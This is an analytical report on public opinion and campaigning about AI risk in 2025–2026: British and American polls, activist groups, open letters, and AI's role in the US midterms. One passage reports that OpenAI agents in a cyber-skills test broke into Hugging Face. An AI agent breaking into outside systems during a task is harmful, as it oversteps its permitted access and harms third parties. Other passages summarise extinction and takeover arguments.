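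In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI might wipe out half of junior office jobs in the next five years. The King's researchers asked respondents how likely they thought this was, whether they were worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI, and whether they thought AI would destroy far more jobs than it created. The researchers did not ask when respondents expected human-level AI.

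| Group | Think the five-year forecast is likely | Worried about the economic impact | Expect far more jobs lost than created |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 56% | 69% | 57% |
| Aged 16 to 29 | 57% | 69% | 56% |
| University students | 63% | 68% | 55% |
| Employers | 59% | 63% | 37% |

Students were 7 points more likely than the public to accept the five-year forecast, but no more worried. They were much more likely to think AI is good for humanity (43% against 24%). Employers were about as likely as everyone else to accept the forecast, though far fewer thought the lost jobs would outnumber the new ones. If a near date were the main source of worry, students should have been the most worried group. But the groups differ in many other ways, as the parties did in Quinnipiac's poll.

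The survey also shows how unusual Blair's decision was. Asked what they would do if they were choosing their first degree again in light of AI, 48% of students said they would choose the same one, 30% would choose a different subject and 12% would not go to university. The 12% leaves out people who had already dropped out over AI, since they weren't in the sample, but most students were adjusting to AI rather than abandoning their plans. Two in five had looked for work they thought AI was less likely to affect, about twice the share among workers (21%).

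Family plans have changed less. Half of parents with children under 30 worried about AI's effect on their child's career, and 16% of those with children aged 11 to 29 had discouraged a career or subject because AI might replace it. Workers worried less about themselves than about the economy, and 38% worried that AI would replace their own job. Young people in Britain keep using AI despite their worries, with about 77% of students using it at least a few times a month. Horn's *Students Are Anxious About Future With A.I. Parents Are Too* describes the same mix of use and anxiety in the United States.

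No published study appears to link distress to when people expect human-level AI. That would require asking the same people both when they expect it and how they have been feeling. King's plans to repeat its survey, so it could add the question about timing. The first round was in April 2026, so the survey can't yet show whether fear is rising.

### The organisations

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants governments to negotiate a treaty that pauses the development of the most powerful AI systems. It recruits ordinary volunteers, and says its methods include letter-writing workshops, short videos, small grants for volunteers, and alliances with artists, worried parents, climate activists and trade unions. The group had chapters in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Spain and Sweden, among other countries. PauseAI says its protest outside Google DeepMind's London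 office in June 2025 was its biggest up to then.

The group's budget is small. The first funding scenario in its roadmap is €200,000. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, said all its staff and activities cost about £100,000 a year, which the international organisation had so far covered. He said that in a year this had paid for two conferences, an event in the European Parliament, an open letter signed by 63 UK politicians, and help organising "the largest AI protest in the world". All of these are the organisers' own claims. PauseAI has had a legal foundation only since February 2024, and gave itself until the middle of 2026 to publish its first annual report.

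Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It uses civil disobedience, and police have arrested members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Civil disobedience takes much more commitment than signing a petition, so fewer people take part, but each participant is better evidence of strong feeling.

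ControlAI, based in London, also wants to prevent superintelligence, and concentrates on legislators. It briefs members of parliament individually and asks them to back binding rules in public. By its own count, more than 100 UK parliamentarians had done so by December 2025. Encode began in 2020 as a youth group opposed to the use of algorithms in criminal justice. It later co-sponsored California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, a milder bill that he signed in 2025. Neither group needs a large membership for this work, and the legislators they persuade could change the law without the public noticing. Their successes are therefore weak evidence that public worry has turned into action.

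The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, has far more money than PauseAI UK. In 2021 the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin gave it tokens that it sold for about $665 million, roughly five thousand times what PauseAI UK now spends in a year. The institute makes grants, lobbies, commissions polls and runs open letters. Its budget reflects how worried one rich donor was, so its advertisements aren't evidence of a mass movement.

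Reliable membership figures for these groups don't seem to exist. PauseAI comes closest to the mobilisation that campaigners predict, but its British branch has a small budget and spends less in a year than many companies pay one AI engineer.

### A book and a statement

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can choose what goals a modern AI system ends up with, because companies grow these systems through training instead of designing them part by part. They say a superintelligence with goals even slightly foreign to ours would use the planet for something other than keeping people alive, and people would lose any fight to stop it. They propose an international treaty under which nobody could own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring.

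The book's title is conditional, and Yudkowsky and Soares decline to name a year because they think the outcome is easier to foresee than the timing. The book reached the New York Times bestseller list, though its buyers probably included many people who wanted to argue with it. It also didn't keep the subject in the news for as long as its publicists probably hoped. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's interview with Soares from the following March, was based on the unmeasured impression that people had moved on to using AI for work, school and planning their children's birthday parties.

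On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a short text that anyone could sign. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The first signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. They also included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser.

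In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought a reasonable version of the prohibition would hardly affect AI development for the next few years. He saw the statement's purpose as creating common knowledge, by showing each signatory how many others opposed a rush to superintelligence. The number of signatures mattered to that purpose, and it rose quickly.

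| When | Signatures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | more than 800 | The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) |
| 22 October 2025 | more than 2,000 | The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* |
| 22 October 2025, evening | more than 15,000 | Future of Life Institute |
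| Soon afterwards | 32,214 | Zvi |
| 26 July 2026 | 71,390 | Future of Life Institute |

The last figure comes from a stored copy of the Statement's website and may be out of date. The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters appears to show a larger figure for the same Statement, 134,015 signatures, but the list's layout leaves some doubt about which letter that figure belongs to. Both numbers come from the institute.

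### Why signatures are weak evidence of growth

A running total of signatures can only rise, so its rise is not evidence that concern grew. The rate of signing is a little more informative, and it fell. At least 15,000 people signed on the first day. Over the next nine months, the average was about 200 a day if the total on 26 July was 71,390, or about 430 if it was 134,015. This drop doesn't show that concern collapsed after October, because signatures follow publicity and the launch had plenty of it.

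Signature counts don't show that support has doubled or quadrupled since the 2023 pause letter, which drew more than 33,700 signatures. The Statement asked for something different, with different celebrities and a different amount of advertising, and many of the same people may have signed both. A repeated survey using the same text each time would give a fairer comparison.

The totals are tiny compared with the number of people who report concern in polls. In June 2026, 52% of American adults, or roughly 140 million people, told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. Even if all 134,015 signatures had come from Americans, there would be fewer than one for every thousand of those concerned adults. In Britain, the 69% who worry about the economic impact of AI job losses amount to nearly 40 million people aged 16 and over. A protest of 10,000 would be enormous for a movement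 whose first protest was tiny, but it would have only about one marcher for every 4,000 people with that worry.

The gap is partly a matter of definition, since a person who dislikes chatbots may have no view on superintelligence. It also depends partly on who was asked to sign. When Battiston and colleagues showed participants a petition during their experiment, about 3% signed. At that rate, America's concerned adults would provide about 4 million signatures. Most of those adults have probably never seen the Statement, so its signature count is better evidence of how many people the campaign reached than of how deeply they worry.

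### Should a campaign name a year?

The argument for using a near date is that it changes which remedies are worth trying. If AGI is twenty years away, campaigners can train researchers, educate voters and work on laws step by step. If it is two years away, most of that work will finish too late, and they can only ask for a halt. Soares told The Atlantic in 2025 that "we've run out of time" to put adequate technical safeguards in place. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, put the danger two years away. A near date also gives supporters a reason to act now.

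A forecast that names a year can lose credibility if that year passes quietly, but in this case critics didn't wait. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. Soon afterwards David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, said "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan said the idea of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes both, along with Daniel Kokotajlo's reply that their posts were "deranged and/or dishonest". The central year of *AI 2027* was still more than a year away, but Kokotajlo and others were moving their own dates later at the time, which made the criticism easier to believe. Some months afterwards they moved them earlier again.

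The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus thinks the damage goes further. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that people who said AGI was imminent gave AI companies free publicity, helped make them rich, and persuaded Washington that the technology was vital to national survival. He fears that when AGI really comes, people will ignore the warnings, as the villagers ignored the boy who cried wolf. He also quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the movement's predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception".

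Marcus is more convincing about credibility than about causes. The companies were also promoting AGI, and spending far more to do it, and he offers no way to separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the marketing. Some of his technical evidence is also out of date. In the summer of 2025 he struggled to find any field in which language models acted without human help, but by the following March METR was measuring success on software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours or more. Still, his point about crying wolf would apply even to a campaigner with excellent judgment. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028 will still see 2028 end without it half the time. A campaigner could honestly argue that "there is a one in ten chance within two years, and that is too high", but this good argument would be hard to use as a slogan.

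Some critics suspect that *AI 2027* used a close date to frighten people. A co-author replied online that they had honestly thought the timeline was that short. That answers the charge of dishonesty, but it doesn't make the next warning more credible.

Others in the movement want to avoid the problem by not naming a year. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Obsolete that the case for AI safety "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, many people should be working on it. Marcus, despite his scorn, agrees that 10 to 20 years is "not a lot". The three disagree much more about forecasts than about whether to prepare. Most of the campaigns' formal texts, including the 2023 letters, the book and the Statement, also don't predict a year for AGI. The Statement's introduction does say that leading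 companies aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade, but this describes the companies' goal and would still be accurate if they missed it.

But a campaign without a date has to give people some other reason to act now, so it must choose whether to emphasise extinction or nearer harms. Marcus complains that "unrealistic melodrama sucks away attention" from cybercrime, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that extinction warnings have this effect on individual readers, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that people ranked extinction last among six themes and jobs first. The campaigns also seem to have decided to put nearer harms first. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched a second open letter, the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The institute's summary presents it as a broad coalition's demand that AI should not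 replace people in ever more roles or concentrate power in unaccountable institutions, and doesn't mention extinction.

The allies PauseAI hopes to win have grievances of this more immediate kind. An illustrator whose work a company used without permission has been wronged by someone she can name. On Van Zomeren and colleagues' account of collective action, that is a better reason to join a protest than a forecast. But if the company pays her for the pictures, she may be satisfied and stop protesting, and PauseAI will have lost an ally while work on superintelligence continues.

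## July to October 2026: incidents, warnings and polls

PauseAI and similar groups had spent three years warning people about what AI might do. Between July and October 2026, a real incident gave people reason to worry, and several people who build AI gave warnings much like the campaigners' own. Polls from that autumn mostly show no more public concern than polls from the spring, contrary to what we would expect if alarming events make the public more worried.

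### The events

The incident involved AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The main events came in this order:

- From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI, by its own account, traced it to its agents on 20 July.
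- In the same month, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier".
- In the week of 5 to 11 September, Jacob Coxon left his research job at Anthropic and warned that AI could kill all humans.
- Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a public estimate of the risk that month.
- On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced AI in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier".
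- By 14 September President Trump had answered that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.
- On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary safety agreement.

Trump has also called the warnings a "hoax", according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The Blaze reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in September to ban the development of superintelligence, and that Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race.

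In the United States, these events coincided with a midterm campaign and local fights over data centres, so a rise in worry could have several causes. A poll showing no change is easier to interpret, although another influence, such as the president's reassurance, could have offset a rise.

### The rise came before the summer

Quinnipiac asks Americans whether AI will do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives, or more harm than good. It has published three readings:

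| Published | More harm | More good | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

The first two rows come from the trend tables of the March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), which had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the other two polls had similar margins, a change between any two polls would have to exceed 4.7 points to be distinguishable from chance. Their margins may have been wider, since a July Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) of 963 voters had a margin of 4.1 points, which would raise the threshold to 5.8. The 11-point rise up to March is well above both thresholds, while the 2-point fall after March is below them. Quinnipiac University describes its September result as little changed.

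So Americans had become more negative about AI months before the agents broke into Hugging Face. On balance, most of the change came from people who previously had no opinion. The share with no opinion fell by 7 points between April 2025 and March 2026, while the share expecting more good fell by only 4 and then held steady at 34% through a summer of bad news.

Worry about work had also grown by March. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, and the share of employed people concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%.

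How pessimistic people appear in a poll depends on which answers they can choose. Gallup (2026) lets them say AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did so in 2026. Only 39% chose "more harm", well below Quinnipiac's figure, though Gallup's figure also rose, from 31% in 2025.

Reuters and the polling company Ipsos have a more frequent series. The share of Americans who said AI was having a negative impact on society went from 36% in August to 39% in September, its highest since March. Reuters covered the September poll in Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), but a rise of 3 points on its own is thin support for that headline. Whether it exceeds chance depends on the size of the polls. For simple random samples of equal size, each poll would need:

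respondents = 1.96² × (0.36 × 0.64 + 0.39 × 0.61) / 0.03² ≈ 2,000

With a design effect of 1.5, the number is 3,000. The August reading also came after the break-in at Hugging Face, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of the September warnings.

Another Reuters/Ipsos question covers the whole summer and is closer to what the warnings were about. In a six-day poll that ended on 5 October, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* describes this as roughly the same share as in August 2025. If the incident and the warnings had persuaded many voters, the October figure should have been noticeably higher, although the share could have fallen and recovered in the fourteen months between the polls.

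### Data centres were different

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania came close to running a before-and-after study by accident. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two rounds of a probability-based panel. The first surveyed 1,330 adults from 17 February to 20 March, and the second surveyed 1,320 from 16 June to 19 July, with 1,241 people taking part in both. The second round ended the day before OpenAI traced the attack to its agents.

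| Opinion | February–March | June–July | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |
| Support new data centres in their area | 21.3% | 14.4% | −6.9 (−10.8 to −3.1) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Government has done too much to regulate AI | 8.2% | 8.3% | +0.1 (−2.8 to +2.9) |
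| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |

If the confidence interval for a change includes zero, chance could explain the change. Only the two data-centre results have intervals that exclude zero. Annenberg reached the same conclusion when it looked only at the people it had interviewed twice, among whom opposition to data centres rose 12.5 points.

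These figures are a baseline for the events of July to September and can't show their effect. They do show that Americans became much more hostile to data centres within four months without becoming more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country. A poll that asked about only one of these would have given an incomplete picture of public opinion on AI.

The political news site *Talking Points Memo* drew a similar distinction in September. Its article *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes the fear of extinction and the opposition to data centres as "two distinct channels of opposition directed at the same thing". Concern about the environment, which people can have without having heard of Hugging Face, probably contributes to the opposition to data centres. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes an Associated Press poll in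 which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025.

### Four polls with nothing to compare

Pollsters ran several large surveys of Americans' views on AI just after the September warnings. There are no earlier results for the main questions, so the polls show how worried people were that autumn but not whether worry had grown. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports on a Politico poll, conducted by the research firm Public First, that began the day after Amodei published his essay. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) presents a YouGov survey from the same week. An Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News describes a poll by AP and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and ABC News ran a poll with the Washington Post and Ipsos.

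| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Margin of error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 | 2.2 points | 48% would pause AI development, 31% would continue |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | 2.5 points | Most worry that AI will act on its own to harm people |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | 2.9 points | 64% say AI is developing too fast |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 2 points | 57% say AI is bad for society |

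The AP-NORC and ABC polls used probability panels.

Polls seem to disagree about what Americans want done about AI largely because they offer different answers. In Politico's poll, nearly half would pause AI development, while CBS found that very few wanted to stop it completely. A person who wants AI companies to slow down has to choose "pause" if the only other choice is to carry on. When Quinnipiac offered four choices in September, 47% chose a middle option, that the companies should slow down, and 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

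People also see AI as worse for society than for themselves. In ABC's poll, 57% said it was bad for society, while 49% said it was bad for them personally and 50% said it was good for them.

### Is it 73%, 63% or 33%?

The polls' figures on human extinction seem to describe different countries. Five polls asked about it between May and October, and each used its own wording:

| Poll | What the respondents said | Share |
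|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind (registered voters) | 62% |
| ABC, October | A high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |
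| The Argument, May–June | Human extinction because of AI is likely (registered voters) | 27% |

The last figure is from Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), which reports a survey of 3,008 voters by the online magazine The Argument.

One person could answer yes to some of these questions and no to others without contradicting herself. Suppose the bookkeeper puts the chance of extinction at 5%, like the median AI researcher in 2023. She would be very concerned about a 5% chance that everyone dies, and she would agree that AI *could* threaten human survival. She might reasonably call the risk moderate. But she would not call extinction likely, and she might not call the risk high. Quinnipiac, Reuters and probably Politico would count her as fearful, while The Argument would not and ABC might not.

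Much of the remaining spread depends on how many answers each pollster adds together. Quinnipiac's 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned and the 35% who were somewhat concerned. Politico's 63% combines the 17% who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one. ABC's 33% is already the sum of the two highest answers, according to *美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展*, a report on the poll by the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. If we count only Quinnipiac's highest answer and Politico's two highest, the three polls give 38%, 37% and 33%.

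This near-agreement is partly coincidence, because "very concerned" describes a feeling and "high risk" an estimate. Still, it suggests that about a third of American adults took the danger very seriously that autumn, and that roughly another third would agree, if asked, that there was some danger.

Even the grave answers may mean less than they appear to. Politico asked respondents to grade the risk that AI "could" destroy humanity, so someone who chose "almost certain" may have been almost certain only that it was possible. Politico's 63% also can't be compared directly with Rethink Priorities' 2023 finding that only 22% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within fifty years. A moderate risk is not the same as a moderate likelihood, as the bookkeeper's 5% shows, and Politico's question had no fifty-year limit.

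### Already worried, or worried about something else?

The polls may have stayed level because most people whom the warnings could have worried were already worried. Half of Americans feared that they or someone in their household would eventually lose a job to AI, according to London Mercury's June report *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*. In April, Chapman University asked 1,221 adults specifically about AI for the first time in its annual survey of American fears. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, and 49.7% that it would harm the economy. Those fears ranked third and seventh in the survey.

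There was still room for more worry, since 45% of Quinnipiac's respondents in March had not said that AI would do more harm than good. The people left may have been unusually hard to alarm. In Annenberg's summer round, 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 9% of people who had not used it in the past month. Someone who finds AI useful every day has her own experience to set against a warning in the news. (Optimists may also simply use AI more, so the use may not be what made them optimistic.)

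Distrust of the messengers may have been another obstacle. Amodei runs an AI company, and 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac in September that they had little or no trust in the leaders of such companies. When Politico asked about those leaders' warnings, about half of respondents thought the leaders sincerely believed that AI could kill humanity, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important. Many people were therefore willing to believe the warnings, but these doubts help to explain why a call for caution from the industry didn't persuade everyone.

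Another possible explanation is that the total amount of worry stayed the same but shifted from jobs to loss of control. Quinnipiac's harm question couldn't detect this shift because it is about day-to-day life. Someone could become terrified of rogue agents and still answer that AI does her more good than harm. The autumn polls do contain signs that people fear AI acting by itself. CBS found that most Americans do. In ABC's poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, the largest share for any risk listed, while 65% saw a high risk to many jobs.

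There are no earlier figures to compare with those, though, and hacking by AI can include a criminal using AI as a tool. Questions that pollsters have repeated give little evidence of a shift. The share of voters who said AI could get out of control was about the same in October as a year earlier, so that worry had apparently not grown. There is also little sign that worry about jobs had shrunk. In the same Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. CBS found in May that most Americans still believed AI would reduce the number of jobs, and in September it again found wide concern about jobs. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the workforce.

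Americans were also more worried about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS reports the same order. This would be surprising if the public's fears had just shifted to rogue AI, but without an earlier poll for comparison, the 33% could still be a large increase.

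The explanation that worry was already high therefore fits better, but a yes-or-no question doesn't measure how worried people are. A voter who vaguely agreed in August 2025 that AI could get out of control, and was losing sleep over it in September 2026, would have counted the same in both polls. The warnings may have made already worried people more worried, which could matter more to a campaign than a few new converts.

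The national average can also stay the same while the parties move in opposite directions. If Amodei's essay had raised concern among Democrats by 6 points and Trump's response had lowered it among Republicans by 6, the national figure would not have moved, assuming equal numbers in each party. Liberals and conservatives may have been diverging for longer, since YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that worry rising among liberals since 2023 and staying level among conservatives. In the autumn, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans in ABC's poll saw a high risk of extinction, and about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. But Quinnipiac had already found a 21-point gap between the parties on concern in March, so the differences in September and October don't show that the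 president's dismissal widened it.

### What a better test would need

A pollster can get a baseline for an unexpected incident by running a survey all year, with a random part of the sample answering each week. The people who answer just before the incident then differ only by chance from those who answer just after it. The questions would have to be in place beforehand and keep the same wording.

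It would also help to interview the same people more than once, as Annenberg did. Because a person's second answer tends to resemble her first, some of the luck in the two samples cancels out:

margin with the same people = margin with fresh samples × √(1 − *r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between people's first and second answers, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. On whether AI would be bad for the country, Annenberg's margin of error for the change was 4.8 points when it treated the two full samples as separate and 3.7 points when it followed individuals, which implies that *r* was about 0.4. To get the 3.7-point margin by surveying new people each time, Annenberg would have needed about 1.7 times as many people. A study would have an 80% chance of detecting a real change of about 5 points with a 3.7-point margin, or about 7 points with a 4.8-point margin.

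Researchers could also use the same interviews to see which individuals had become more or less worried, even if those changes cancelled out in the overall figures. However, people who answer questions about AI every few months may start to follow the subject more closely than other people do. Researchers could check for this by also interviewing a smaller fresh sample in each round.

The survey would need to ask about several worries separately, each on a scale of perhaps 0 to 10, to distinguish fear of rogue agents from a general dislike of AI. A break-in by AI agents should raise worry about loss of control much more than about electricity bills. If both rose equally, something else was probably responsible. The survey should also ask, at the end, whether respondents had heard of the incident. Those who had would be people who follow the news, so a comparison with everyone else should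 account for how worried each group was beforehand.

A later round of polling could show how long any effect lasted. No pollster appears to have published a repeat of these questions in November or December 2026, so it is unclear whether the September warnings had a delayed effect, or a brief one that had faded by the time Ipsos began ABC's poll on 9 October.

The survey should also ask when people expect human-level AI, because none of that year's extinction questions mentioned a date.

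## November 2026: AI in the US midterm elections

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 produced seemingly conflicting evidence about whether worry about AI affected how Americans voted. In one survey of voters, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. In another, 1% named AI as what drove their vote. Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI, and sided against the industry in 40 of them.

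### Expecting extinction, voting on something else

In June, voters' worry about AI had little connection to how highly they ranked it as a political issue. The Argument polled registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. Jain reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top-two issue.

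That leaves about 2% of voters who both thought AI was likely to end humanity and put it in their top two issues. So about 7% of voters who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of other voters (4 ÷ 73). Because the published figures are rounded, the 2% figure could be anywhere from 1% to 3%, and the two groups may not differ at all.

A voter with two choices can pick prices and health care and still care a great deal about AI, so The Argument's headline goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". She may think that no government could prevent extinction, or that it is decades away. She may also have said "likely" without much thought.

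Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that AI's danger stays theoretical to voters until they see it in their own lives. As evidence, they cited voters' opposition to a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Yank-Jacobs feared that only a crisis would make AI a priority. Jain compared AI to abortion. Overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights nationally, was always unpopular, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned Roe in 2022. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a few weeks after the poll, but the attack didn't harm most voters, so it was a poor test of this theory.

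### AI's rank before the vote

In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (October 2026), 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, behind the economy (84%) and ahead of environment and climate policy (41%). The share was 54% among supporters of Democratic candidates, where AI ranked ninth, and 34% among supporters of Republican candidates, where it ranked twelfth.

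The 44% sounds high because voters could call as many issues very important as they liked. The percentages for the 16 issues add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight of them very important.

Gallup asked 1,057 registered voters in October which issues were extremely important to their vote. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war in Iran ranked highest. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* puts those three at 50%, 50% and 47%, and climate change last of 11 topics at 29%. It gives no figure for AI, but if AI was among the 11, at least 29% of voters called it extremely important.

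Republicans and Democrats can both dislike something that neither party puts near the top of its list. PBS News's *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which Americans had become more concerned about AI's effect on the environment over the past year. *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, in The Free Press Journal, mentions a Marquette poll that found strong opposition to data centres among Wisconsin voters, who nevertheless ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

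### 56% or 1%?

The 56% comes from a survey by the pollster SSRS. According to the encyclopedia article *2026 United States elections*, four television networks, the Associated Press and Fox News all used this survey, so matching figures from NBC, CBS and AP don't confirm one another. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. The Free Press Journal describes the same question as being about "AI and data centers". With either wording, a voter worried only about her power bill could have answered "crucial".

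The 1% comes from a post-election survey of voters by the polling firm Cygnal. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, gave the figure at a Newsweek webinar on 10 November, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. AI was the "bottom option" among the things that drove votes.

These results don't contradict each other, because the pollsters asked for different things. Suppose the bookkeeper calls corruption crucial, the cost of living crucial and data centres a major factor. Asked what drove her vote, she says the cost of living. She belongs to the 56% but not to the 1%. AI's share falls steeply as the questions allow fewer answers:

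| Poll | What respondents did | Share for AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, October | Rated each issue ("very important") | 44% |
| SSRS, November | Rated each factor ("crucial") | 23% |
| The Argument, May–June | Named two top issues | 6% |
| J.L. Partners, November | Picked one issue | 9% at most |
| Cygnal, November | Named what drove their vote | 1% |

Other issues lose support in the same way, though not all by as much. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in the SSRS survey called government corruption crucial, and slightly fewer said the same of the cost of living. For AI, the share was 23%, less than half of either. When the polling firm J.L. Partners had voters pick one issue on election day, a third picked the cost of living or the economy, and no other issue got more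 than 9%, according to Yeni Şafak's *Over a third of Trump’s 2024 voters skipped midterms* (2026). So fewer than one in ten picked corruption, which most voters in the SSRS survey had called crucial.

If the three polls reached similar voters, about two in three people who called the cost of living crucial would also put it first, compared with fewer than one in five for corruption and about one in 23 for AI. These estimates are rough because the pollsters offered different lists of issues and J.L. Partners' cost-of-living category also included the economy. But they suggest that AI is unusually likely to rank fourth or fifth among a voter's issues.

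An issue that doesn't drive votes can still matter to a politician. In Pew Research Center's survey, 61% of voters disliked leaders who support building data centres near them, and 8% liked such leaders. A candidate who reads that probably won't lead with AI in her speeches, but she will be more cautious about welcoming a data centre. AI hadn't driven the votes of Cygnal's respondents, but when the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they ranked AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

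Cygnal works for Republicans, whose president had promoted data centres, so a low figure suited its side. However, the 6% in The Argument's poll and the maximum of 9% in J.L. Partners' also suggest that few voters put AI first. Cygnal hadn't always played the subject down. Its August poll release, *What Is a Populist?* (2026), listed data centres among the forces shaping the midterm electorate.

Climate Power, an advocacy group with the opposite interest, published a Hart Research exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The poll shows which party benefited from the issue, but not how many votes the issue moved.

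### What the local measures did

The election database Ballotpedia published its count three days after the vote. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, lists each kind of measure:

| Measure | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban, approved | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Partial ban, approved | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
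| Six-month moratorium, approved | 3 | Maine |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees, approved | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin |
| Non-binding statement of opposition, approved | 2 | Illinois |
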